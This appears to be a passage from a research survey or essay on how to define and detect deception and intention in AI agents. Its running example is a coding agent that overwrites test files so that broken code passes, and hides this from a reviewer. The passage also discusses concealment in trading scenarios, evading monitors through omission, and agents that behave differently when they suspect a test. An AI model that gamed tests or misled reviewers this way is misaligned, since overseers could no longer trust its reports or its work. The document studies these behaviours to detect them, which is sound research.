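We can extend the coding agent example by adding a reviewer whom the agent could deceive. The agent's code has a 90% chance of working. After finishing the code, the agent sees whether it works and decides whether to overwrite the test file. The reviewer sees only whether the tests pass, then accepts or rejects the code. The agent gets 10 units if the code is accepted and loses 1 unit for overwriting the file. The reviewer gets 1 unit for accepting working code or rejecting broken code.

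| Agent's policy | Utility if the code works | Utility if the code is broken | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overwrite | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Overwrite only if the code is broken | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Always overwrite | 9 | 9 | 9 |

These figures assume that the reviewer accepts the code whenever the tests pass. She has good reason to, because even if the agent overwrites the tests whenever its code is broken, 90% of the passes she sees come from working code. The deception works because it is rare, as in the war game.

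When the exploitation is *concealed*, the agent deceives her. It intends her to accept the code, because if acceptance of broken code were guaranteed, never overwriting the file would be worth 10, more than the 9.9 the agent gets now. She falsely believes that the code works. The agent doesn't share this belief, since it overwrites the file only because the code is broken.

The agent need not tell her anything false. It can write "all tests pass", which is true, or write nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that a person cannot lie by omitting to say something, so writing nothing is not a lie. A monitor that checks only whether an agent's statements are true would miss both cases.

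If the agent *discloses* the exploitation by writing in its summary that it couldn't fix the code and replaced the tests, the reviewer has no false belief and so isn't deceived. An agent that wants the reviewer's acceptance gains nothing by disclosing this, because she will then reject the code. But an agent that values only the recorded pass still gets what it wants and still meets the three-part test, so it exploits its reward deliberately without deceiving anyone.

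Smith and colleagues describe similarly open behavior in a real model, Google's Gemma 3. The prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong answer and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A benchmark that checked only the letter would have recorded this as deception. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was trying both to refuse and to follow the format instruction.

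A disclosure also has to reach the reviewer. The agent might mention the new tests in a long log, where she misses the line. If it expected her to read the log, the failure was accidental, as with the garbled message. If it chose the log because she never reads it, it concealed the exploitation. The text is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention, such as fixing the reviewer's decision in advance.

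Finally, suppose an *automatic grader* replaces the reviewer. A test script makes no decisions and has no utility, so in the model it is an ordinary variable with a fixed rule. Information that the code was broken would not change what it records. It therefore has no beliefs, and an agent that gets broken code past it has exploited it without deceiving it.

An engineer might read the score later and ship the broken code. If the agent's utility is U = 10R, no causal path leads from her decision to that utility, so by Ward and colleagues' soundness theorem the agent cannot intend her decision. Under this definition it has not deceived her, even if it was certain she would be misled. Her false belief is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. A developer might reasonably want to count this as a failure of honesty anyway, which would require something like oblique intent.

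### Does the audience's ignorance matter?

To illustrate the problem of identifying deception from output alone, Shkolnikov describes a system that tosses two coins. One decides whether it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks like deception, but the system did not conceal the trade in order to influence anyone.

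He looked for such an effect in two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, by having each play a trading agent that had acted on a tip. He then asked whether the agent had received non-public information and measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer "no". In some runs, the prompt stated that the manager receiving the report already knew about the tip. A model that conceals in order to mislead should conceal less in those runs, because concealment is less useful against someone who already knows.

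Both models preferred concealment more when the manager did not know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. But these averages depend heavily on wording. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. The study is a single-author preprint about a fictional scenario, and a follow-up on how the prompt described the manager's beliefs was inconclusive. The results are some evidence that the reader's ignorance influences what models prefer to report, but they don't establish that the models have a stable aim of misleading people.

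### Checking a policy for deception

A program can apply the definition if we know the whole game. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) presents one that takes a signaller's policy and an honest reference policy. For every setting of the game, it computes whether the signaller intends the target's decision, whether each agent believes the proposition, and whether the proposition is true. It labels the signaller's policy deceptive if all the conditions for deception hold in at least one setting.

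They tried it on the war game and a betting game. In the betting game, the target guesses a number from 0 to 2 that only the signaller can see. The signaller gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one. Even if it lies every such time, its reports are right 90% of the time, so the target should keep following them.

Without any safeguard, the signaller learned the deceptive policy in both games. Sahbane and colleagues compared two safeguards. *Shielding* runs the check during training and adopts a better policy only if that policy passes. *Path-specific objectives* train the signaller as though it had no influence on the target's decision. In the war game, both safeguards led to the best honest policy. In the betting game, only shielding did. The signaller trained with path-specific objectives learned nothing useful there, because influencing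 the target was its only way to gain anything. A coding agent trained with path-specific objectives would also lose its incentive to write informative summaries for the reviewer.

The experiment is a proof of concept, as Sahbane and colleagues say. Each game lasts one step, the target's policy never changes, and the best policies are easy to find by hand. The check must also cover every setting, of which the war game has 2 and the betting game has 6, but a realistic game could have too many to check.

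Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from, and the definition of intention makes this requirement stricter than it may look. If the reference policy in the war game were "always defend", the signaller's bluff would do only as well as that policy, even with no outcomes guaranteed. The signaller would then intend nothing under the definition, and the bluff would pass the check.

### Definitions that leave intention out

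Some researchers avoid these difficulties by dropping intention. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, base their definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. A signal is deceptive if it leads a receiver to act in a way that meets three conditions:

- the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
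- the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's own.

This definition is meant to work without assuming that the system has mental states, but it still depends on the signaller's beliefs. The umpire does not count as deceptive, because the umpire and the player believe the same thing.

The definition handles the submarine case less well. Suppose the law requires a captain to warn a rival about a minefield, and he does so honestly, but noise garbles the message. He gains from the rival's loss, the rival acted rationally, and their beliefs differ, so all three conditions hold. To separate deception from accidents and errors, such as a single garbled message, Chen and colleagues look for further signs of strategy. The signal should become more likely as its payoff rises, recur in similar contexts, and have a measurable effect on what the receiver believes and does.

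Chen and colleagues allow the receiver to be an evaluation system, and they count modifying unit tests to pass a coding evaluation as deceptive. This is broader than Ward and colleagues' definition, under which a test script cannot be deceived because it has no beliefs. The broader definition is useful for monitoring because a developer can act on a false score without first working out the agent's goal.

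But the disk-space agent also produces a false pass, and it could gain from one if passes earn reward during training. To distinguish it from the cheat, we would have to check whether each agent overwrites the file more often when a pass is worth more, which only the cheat would do. That would be a test of whether the pass is a reason for acting, which is what the intention condition was meant to determine.

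Smith and colleagues suspected in 2025 that models which modify tests after reinforcement learning mostly do so from habit rather than through this kind of reasoning, though they did not measure this. They distinguish deception that works through the target's beliefs, such as a bluff in poker, from a conditioned response. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go and play in the garden. It has misled its owner, but perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is the likelier explanation. Similarly, a coding agent would be more likely to be acting from habit if it kept replacing the tests after its developer had guaranteed it a pass.

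## Inferring intention from how behaviour changes

Definition 6 requires us to know the agent's causal model and utility, and for a neural network we usually know neither. But we can change the agent's environment and watch what it does. Ward and colleagues base a second definition, *behavioural intention*, on this idea and prove that it agrees with Definition 6 for a certain kind of ideal agent.

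### Policy oracles and Definition 13

A *policy oracle* is a function that takes an intervention on the environment and gives the policy the agent would adopt under it. Ward and colleagues take the idea from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The definition does not specify how the agent comes to adopt the new policy. Developers might retrain the agent, give it new data or tell it what has changed.

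Take the coding agent that values a recorded pass at 10 and subtracts its effort (2 for honest work, 1 for overwriting, 0 for doing nothing). This is part of its policy oracle, along with the expected utilities behind it:

| Intervention | Honest work | Overwriting | Doing nothing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 0 | Overwrites |
| Test file locked | 3 | −1 | 0 | Works honestly |
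| Pass guaranteed on solvable problems | 3 | 9 | 5 | Overwrites |
| Pass guaranteed on unsolvable problems | 8 | 9 | 5 | Overwrites |
| Pass guaranteed on all problems | 8 | 9 | 10 | Nothing |

Definition 13 uses only the last column, which is all an outside observer sees. It keeps the first and third conditions of Definition 6 but replaces the comparison of expected utilities. Suppose an agent normally follows policy π, and we fix the variables in Y, in the settings in W, at the values π would have given them. The agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if this makes it switch to a different policy and no smaller set of variables or settings would do so.

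The coding agent changes its policy only when we guarantee a pass on all problems, so it behaviourally intends the pass on both kinds.

Definition 13 has no reference set, because the agent shows us the alternative by switching to it, and here it switches to doing nothing. A charge of cheating requires comparing overwriting the tests with honest work, so we would have to rule out doing nothing. But then the agent would still overwrite the tests even if a pass were guaranteed, because overwriting takes less effort and would be worth 9, while honest work would be worth 8.

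*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* calls Ward and colleagues' account of intention behavioural rather than mentalistic. That description fits Definition 13 better than Definition 6, which depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a simpler behavioural definition that needs no intervention. For an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment, a policy is evidence of intention towards an outcome if no other policy would make that outcome more likely. Overwriting the tests guarantees a pass, so the exploiter meets this condition. But so does the agent that runs a clean-up command to free disk space and replaces the test file as a side effect. We need to change the environment to tell these two agents apart.

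### Theorem 14 and its proof

According to Theorem 14, behavioural and subjective intention coincide if the agent meets two assumptions:

- It is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises its expected utility under every intervention.
- It follows π instead of an alternative π̂ only if π is strictly better. If the two tie, it follows π̂.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent following π gets the same expected utility if outcomes are fixed at the values π would give them. In symbols, EU(π) = EU(π; Y←π in W).

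Suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when we fix the outcomes in Y. If it had no subjective intention, π would be worth more than π̂ is with those outcomes fixed, that is, EU(π) > EU(π̂; Y←π in W). Fixing the outcomes doesn't change the value of π, so the agent would have switched to a worse policy. A robustly optimal agent never does this, so it must have had the subjective intention.

Now suppose the agent has the subjective intention. Once we fix the outcomes, π̂ is at least as good as π. If π̂ is better, a robustly optimal agent has to abandon π. If they tie, it abandons π by the second assumption, so its behaviour changes in either case.

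Ward and colleagues' proof does not cover minimality, but the argument extends to it. If the reference set contains every policy the agent might switch to, the two definitions agree on each possible choice of variables and settings, and therefore on which choices are minimal.

Robust optimality is a very strong assumption. The agent must respond perfectly to every intervention, including artificial ones such as guaranteeing a pass only on unsolvable problems, and must know how its environment works. An agent that wrongly thinks the tests are out of date does not qualify, because replacing them doesn't get it the working code it wants. The theorem therefore doesn't cover mistaken agents, although a developer would want to identify them.

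If we drop the assumption, Definition 13 ascribes intent almost everywhere. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may do so for any system that adapts its behaviour under intervention. For example, a model that answered differently whenever we reworded a prompt would count as intending whatever the new wording happened to guarantee.

### Agents with nothing to gain by stopping

The second assumption matters when the agent doesn't care about effort, so that U = 10R. If we guarantee this agent a pass, it gets 10 whether it overwrites the tests, works honestly or does nothing. It has no reason to stop overwriting the tests, so it may carry on. The behavioural test would then miss an agent that had overwritten them only to get the pass.

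The assumption rules this out, but it cannot hold between every pair of policies, because an agent facing a three-way tie would have nothing left to choose. In their appendix, Ward and colleagues describe π̂ as a baseline policy, which the agent leaves only to get higher utility. The choice of baseline can affect the verdict, just as the choice of reference set can. If we guarantee the pass only on unsolvable problems, honest work ties with overwriting at 10, while doing nothing is worth 5. An agent whose baseline is honest work would then stop overwriting, but an agent whose baseline is doing nothing would not.

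A small penalty for overwriting breaks the tie, as long as it is large enough to affect the agent's choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) models agents that reliably reject an option only if another is better by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and only overwriting is penalised. If the penalty is 3 or more, overwriting no longer beats honest work by more than 2, so we can't rely on the agent to overwrite in the first place. If the penalty is 2 or less, the agent may keep overwriting after we guarantee the pass. The penalty therefore has to be between 2 and 3. If the threshold were 2.5 or higher, no penalty would work.

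### What changes in behaviour reveal about beliefs

We can also learn what an agent believes from the point at which it switches policies. Suppose an engineer locks the test file with probability q, and an agent with U = 10R must choose before it knows whether the file is locked. Overwriting is worth 10(1 − q) and honest work is worth 5, so the agent switches to honest work when q passes 0.5. If it switched at 0.3 instead, honest work would have to be worth 7 to it, and we could infer that it expected to solve 70% of problems.

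Richens and Everitt use switching points like these to show that an agent's optimal policies over a large enough range of interventions almost always determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the model reconstructed from its policies is approximate, and the error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

Ward and colleagues cite this result in support of their behavioural definition, but it applies less directly than they suggest. The proof covers only tasks where the agent's decision does not affect its environment, such as labelling images. The coding agent's decision affects its utility through the test file and the recorded pass, so the proof does not cover it. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. A later paper, *General agents contain world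 models* (2025), proves that an agent that can generalise to a wide range of tasks has a world model encoded in its policy. It also notes that the proof does not establish how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows.

We learn much less from logs of ordinary behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%, so the AI prescribes A. Now suppose another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at the same level. In one causal model that fits all the data, A then works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. In another that fits the data equally well, A works for 40% and B for 80%. We can't tell from the logs which model the AI has learned, so we can't predict whether it will switch to B.

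They also prove that if an agent is told that some part of its environment has changed, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. So a message such as "we have updated the grading" would be a poor test of a coding agent, because we wouldn't know what change the agent had in mind when it responded.

### The CoinRun agents

Ward and colleagues first apply Definition 13 to experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization*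 (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Ward and colleagues treat placing the coin directly in front of the agent as guaranteeing that the agent gets it. They infer that the default agent did not intend to get the coin, because it still runs to the end, and that the agent with more varied training did intend to, because it changes course. They accept that they cannot check every minimal set of outcomes, and that the experiment establishes only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the default agent's policy.

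The experiments do not quite fit this description. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random accessible places, not directly in front of the agent, so the agent was not guaranteed to get it. An agent that wants the coin changes course because its old route no longer leads there. This change is good evidence about what the agent is pursuing, but it comes from breaking the link between the old policy and the coin. Guaranteeing the coin would mean awarding it wherever the agent went, which would be awkward to test in this game because reaching the coin ends the episode.

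An agent's success rate also needs to be compared with a baseline before it is treated as evidence of what the agent wanted. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The result of a single intervention can also fit several goals. An agent that runs to the end of the level might be trying to go right or trying to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports the first explanation. However, the part of the system that had learned to estimate future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Definition 13 is based on the agent's behaviour, so it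 would count moving right as the goal even though stopping was better according to the system's own estimates.

### GPT-4 and guaranteed outcomes

Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that fixed some outcome, and counted a response with a different meaning as a change of policy. They argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough across tasks such as programming and translation for Theorem 14 to apply approximately. But they don't prove an approximate version of the theorem, and even an agent that ignores only small differences in utility can fail the test.

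In one scenario, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help.

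In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hint if the user had already suggested a banana, but still hinted if the user had suggested an apple. The apple case makes it less likely that GPT-4 was just reacting to a mention of fruit.

They also tested a means to this end by telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, then moved on to "banana" once the user mentioned a monkey. Since the researchers had given GPT-4 its goal, these examples mainly check that the test detects an intention they already had reason to expect.

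In the hardest case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and GPT-4 did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order to* teach him how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, just as Louis did not recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. If so, the added sentence corrected its beliefs, and it had not intended to teach anyone to make explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. If so, they think it may have intended to teach the user to make explosives.

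That intention is possible under the second reading, but the refusal still isn't evidence for it. The proof of Theorem 14 compares policies using the same beliefs and utility before and after the intervention. If the added sentence changed either, we can't infer from the refusal why GPT-4 translated the instructions. A refusal would also be a strange response from a model whose aim had just been achieved.

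As a control, the user could mention that the text is about C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4 would explain the change, and we could discard the supposed intention. This wouldn't decide between the two readings, since the mention could have changed either what GPT-4 believed or what it cared about. To tell which, we could first ask it in a separate conversation what the French text describes.

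### Tests for a coding agent

The following tests are a new proposal that applies Definition 13 to the coding example. They compare three agents that all overwrite the test file when nobody intervenes:

- The *exploiter* values a recorded pass at 10.
- The *mistaken agent* assigns a value of 10 to working code with a recorded pass. It thinks its code already works and the tests are out of date.
- The *habitual agent* overwrites the file whatever the circumstances.

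The exploiter and the mistaken agent also subtract the usual costs of effort. The numbers in brackets are the values of what the agent does and of its alternative, in the agent's own model.

| Intervention | Exploiter | Mistaken agent | Habitual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| We guarantee a pass and tell the agent that its code is still broken | Does nothing (10; overwriting 9) | Repairs the code (3; overwriting −1) | Overwrites |
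| We guarantee working code | Does nothing (10; overwriting 9) | Overwrites (9; doing nothing 0) | Overwrites |
| We record a pass only if the code works, so overwriting no longer affects the score | Works on the code (3; overwriting −1) | Submits its code as it is (10; overwriting 9) | Overwrites |
| We tell the agent that the tests are correct and that overwriting them is not a fix | Overwrites (9; honest work 3) | Repairs the code (3; overwriting −1) | Overwrites |
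| We guarantee that the overseer will accept the code | Overwrites (9; honest work 3) | Overwrites (9; doing nothing 0) | Overwrites |

If we guarantee a pass and tell the agent that its code is broken, an exploiter does nothing, because it no longer has a reason to overwrite the file and doesn't care about the code. A mistaken agent starts to repair the code. Both stop overwriting the file, so we can only tell them apart by what they do next. If we guaranteed the pass without mentioning the code, the mistaken agent would also do nothing, because it would think it already had everything it wanted.

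**Guaranteed working code** makes the exploiter stop overwriting the file, because working code passes the tests and gets it the score. The mistaken agent continues, because it already thinks its code works and that the old tests will reject it anyway. It is therefore easy to mistake stopping for a sign that the agent wanted working code. If we also told the mistaken agent that the working code would pass the existing tests, both agents would stop.

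The best way to separate the exploiter from the habitual agent is to remove the effect of overwriting on the score. The exploiter then gains 4 by switching to honest work, whereas it gains only 1 by stopping when a pass is guaranteed. It would switch even if it didn't care about effort, because honest work would be worth 5 and overwriting 0. This test has the same weakness as the naive test in the example of Louis's bomb. If an agent wanted both a higher score and a shorter test run, and either was enough reason to overwrite the file, it would keep overwriting and look like the habitual agent. In that case, we would have to guarantee both outcomes together.

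**Telling the agent that overwriting is not a fix** distinguishes the mistaken agent, which would stop, from the other two. The exploiter already knew this, and the habitual agent doesn't respond to information. But the exploiter might also stop if it took the message as a threat, since it would switch to honest work if it expected a penalty of more than 6 for overwriting.

**Guaranteeing acceptance by the overseer** doesn't help us tell these agents apart, because none of them acts to get it. But an agent that overwrites the file to get broken code past a reviewer would stop if acceptance were guaranteed, so we can use the guarantee to test for intended deception.

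If we record only whether the agent overwrites the file, two of these tests are enough to identify all three agents. When we guarantee a pass and mention that the code is broken, only the habitual agent continues. When we say that overwriting is not a fix, only the mistaken agent stops. (Whether a habit can itself involve intention is a separate question, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that it might under one legal definition.)

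### What a sound test needs

**The agent must notice and believe the intervention.** If we announce the guaranteed pass in a file the exploiter never opens, it will keep overwriting the tests and look like the habitual agent. Partial belief causes the same problem. Suppose the exploiter assigns probability b to our guarantee being genuine. Doing nothing is worth 10b and overwriting is still worth 9, so the exploiter stops overwriting only if b is greater than 0.9. Removing the effect of overwriting on the score requires less trust, because the exploiter switches to honest work once it is more than 60% sure that overwriting won't help.

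A model that repeats our announcement may still be playing along without believing it, as in the role-play experiments by Smith and colleagues. It would be more convincing to make the guarantee true and show the agent evidence of this, such as records of earlier submissions that passed without any change to the tests.

**Only the guarantee should change.** Suppose training has taught an agent to replace the tests whenever it sees an error message. If we guarantee a pass by hiding the errors, the agent will stop replacing the tests, and its habit will look like a strategy. We should instead leave the errors visible and tell the agent that they won't affect the score. We should also try a control message that mentions the tests and the score in the same way but guarantees nothing. A change that follows both messages can't be due to the guarantee.

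**We need several runs of each prompt.** Definition 13 compares policies, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so each response is a sample from a policy. Suppose an agent overwrites the file in 60% of runs, whether or not a pass is guaranteed. If we take a run in which it overwrote the file and repeat it once with a guaranteed pass, the agent will leave the file alone 40% of the time by chance. Ward and colleagues give one response for each GPT-4 prompt, which is enough to illustrate the method but not to estimate how often the response changes.

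The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If a guarantee cuts overwriting from 60% to 40%, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 43 percentage points with 10 runs in each condition, and about 14 with 100. An agent that overwrites the file only some of the time also fits the theory poorly, because overwriting is worth 9 to an exploiter and honest work 3, so a robustly optimal exploiter would overwrite every time.

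**We should decide in advance what counts as a meaningful change.** Ward and colleagues look for a difference in meaning, which leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. For a coding agent, we can check whether it overwrote the file, and predict beforehand what it will do instead. If we compared 20 independent features of its behaviour, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if its behaviour had not changed.

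**The agent may suspect a test.** A message that guarantees a pass whatever the agent does is an odd thing for a developer to write. Suppose the exploiter expects to lose 10 if it overwrites the file during a test. If it assigns probability s to being tested, overwriting is worth 9 − 10s, while honest work is still worth 3. If the message raises s above 0.6, the exploiter has a reason to stop overwriting even if it doesn't believe the guarantee. We would then wrongly attribute the change to the guarantee.

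An equally odd message that guarantees nothing would help expose this. We could also build the guarantee into the environment without announcing it, but then the agent might not notice it. If the agent suspects a test from the start, it may never overwrite the file, which leaves us with no behaviour to explain.

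## Which systems can be said to intend anything

The definitions of intention start from a model in which somebody has already marked one variable as a decision and another as a utility. Those labels are reasonable for a man who burns down his garage, but less obviously so for a thermostat, a frozen neural network or the process that trained the network. We need an independent way to tell which systems should be modelled this way.

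### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose finding the decisions and utilities by experiment. On their account, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

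The main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If we put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left.

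To formalise this, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a *mechanism* variable, which sets the rule for the ordinary one. The mouse's policy is the mechanism behind its choice. If changing another mechanism changes the policy, they draw an arrow from that mechanism to the policy.

A further experiment separates ends from means. We cut a variable off from everything it affects, then check whether the policy still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice was, so its position is only a means. Similarly, the exploiting coding agent responds to a lock on the test file only because the file affects the recorded pass.

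Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. Two of these resemble the assumptions of Theorem 14: agents maximise expected utility after every such change, and they don't switch between equally good policies without a reason. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If an engineer logs the overwritten file but leaves out the choice that produced it, the procedure may label the file as the decision.

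### Adapting is a low bar

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. A better thermostat could run the device for a minute, measure whether the room gets warmer, and reverse its rule if not. It would then adapt to a change in what its actions do. It would also stop running the heater if something else kept the room at 20 degrees. An observer who counted that as a change of policy would have to conclude that the thermostat intends the room to be at 20 degrees.

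Ward and colleagues reply that the better we can model a system as a utility maximiser, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intent to it. A utility that falls as the room gets further from 20 degrees predicts how the better thermostat uses a cooler. It doesn't predict what the thermostat does about an open window, which a person who wanted a warm room would close, so the model works only over a small range of changes. A language model that answers differently whenever we reword a prompt adapts to far more changes, but there may be no simple utility that predicts how.

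This reply needs some limit on which utilities we may use, because any policy maximises *some* utility, such as one that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids this trivial result by measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. With that restriction the reply has some content, but it makes intention a matter of degree, whereas Definition 13 gives only a yes or a no.

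### An exploit learned in training

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the agent learns to overwrite its test file. The developer then freezes the agent and deploys it. Later, an engineer changes the grader so that overwriting no longer produces a pass. Taking effort into account, overwriting is now worth −1 and honest work is worth 3. Retraining would make the agent switch to honest work, but without it the agent may keep overwriting and lose 1 on every problem.

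Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen policy of this kind is generally not an agent, because it can no longer adapt, but that the training process is one. Likewise, they don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently.

On this view, the training process is what intends the pass, and it intends the overwritten file as a means. It also doesn't believe, in the functional sense, that the code works, because it would reinforce overwriting whether the code worked or not. So it meets all three conditions for deliberate exploitation. That is a very odd thing to say of an algorithm that adjusts numbers, but it identifies the training reward as the source of the exploit. The developer can correct the reward and retrain, but explaining to the deployed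 agent that the tests matter would achieve nothing.

Language models complicate this because their behaviour can change while their weights stay frozen. For example, a model may stop overwriting the tests when told in its prompt that a pass is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues count this as a change of policy, which is why they ask what GPT-4 itself intends. We could instead define the policy as the whole rule from prompts to responses, which stays the same. Under either definition, if the deployed model responds to information about what its actions will achieve, we can investigate what it is acting for without retraining it.

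| What stops the overwriting once it no longer earns a pass | What adapts | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the deployed model | The model itself | Watch for other exploits |
| Only retraining | The training process | Correct the reward and retrain |
| Only rewriting the program by hand | The programmers | Change the design |

The system that adapts may also include more than one component. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which an *actor* chooses actions on the advice of a *critic*, which tries to predict the reward. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. If we model the two components as a single agent, it has an incentive to control the reward, as we would expect.

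### Intent in the design

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* attributes the intent to the people who built the system. The paper argues that a developer who designs an algorithm to promote a proposition the algorithm does not encode as true has made "an explicit design choice" and must accept responsibility for the result.

This describes a game character that somebody programmed to bluff well enough, but it fits the coding agent poorly, because its developer rewarded passing tests hoping to get working code and never chose the overwriting. The same paper discusses language models that deceived in evaluations even though, it argues, nobody had designed or trained them to. For such cases, an account based on design implies either that there was no intention or that the developers intended something they didn't want.

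We can hold a developer responsible for a false test pass whether the deployed model intended it, the training process did, or neither did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's trolley example showed that a person can be blameworthy for an outcome he didn't intend if he could have prevented it. A developer who knew that agents sometimes overwrite their tests, and left the test file writable anyway, could have prevented the false pass.

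### A graded measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. They object that *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no verdict that can depend on whether the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms. Their alternative, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random.

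A system can pursue a goal badly, so the prediction has to allow for every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. With a single decision, this policy chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × EU(d)). When β is 0, the choice is completely random. As β grows, the best option becomes more likely, and a negative β favours the worst. If there are n options, the measure is:

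MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(D) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β is the predicted policy, and E is the average over the decisions that the actual policy π makes. If there are several decisions, we add their terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns this a probability of 0.8 and has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If it always went towards the cheese, it would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

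We can apply the same formula to the coding agent with an unlocked test file and no penalty for effort. It has three options, so the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10. If the goal is a recorded pass, honest work is worth 5, overwriting the test file is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the goal is working code, honest work is worth 5 and the other two options are worth 0.

| What the agent always does | Score for a recorded pass | Score for working code |
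|---|---|---|
| Overwrites | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Works honestly | 0 | 1.10 |
| Does nothing | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Overwriting the tests gets the maximum score for a pass because it is the single best option. Honest work scores 0 because it is the middle option, which no value of β makes more likely than one in three. An agent that overwrote the tests 80% of the time and otherwise worked honestly would score 0.56.

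Doing nothing scores as highly as overwriting because MEG also counts reliably *avoiding* an outcome as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that policies that do worse than chance could be given a negative score. Doing nothing would then score −1.10 for a pass, and overwriting would score −0.41 for working code. But a reader could still wrongly infer from the negative score that the cheat avoids working code, when it is indifferent to it.

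A larger problem is that the MEG score depends only on what the agent does in this environment. The exploiter, the mistaken agent, the habitual agent and the agent that wants disk space all overwrite the file every time, so they all score 1.10 for the goal of getting a pass. If the file is locked, an agent that works honestly scores 1.10 for both goals, whichever it has. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might help. This would bring MEG closer to the tests based on Definition 13.

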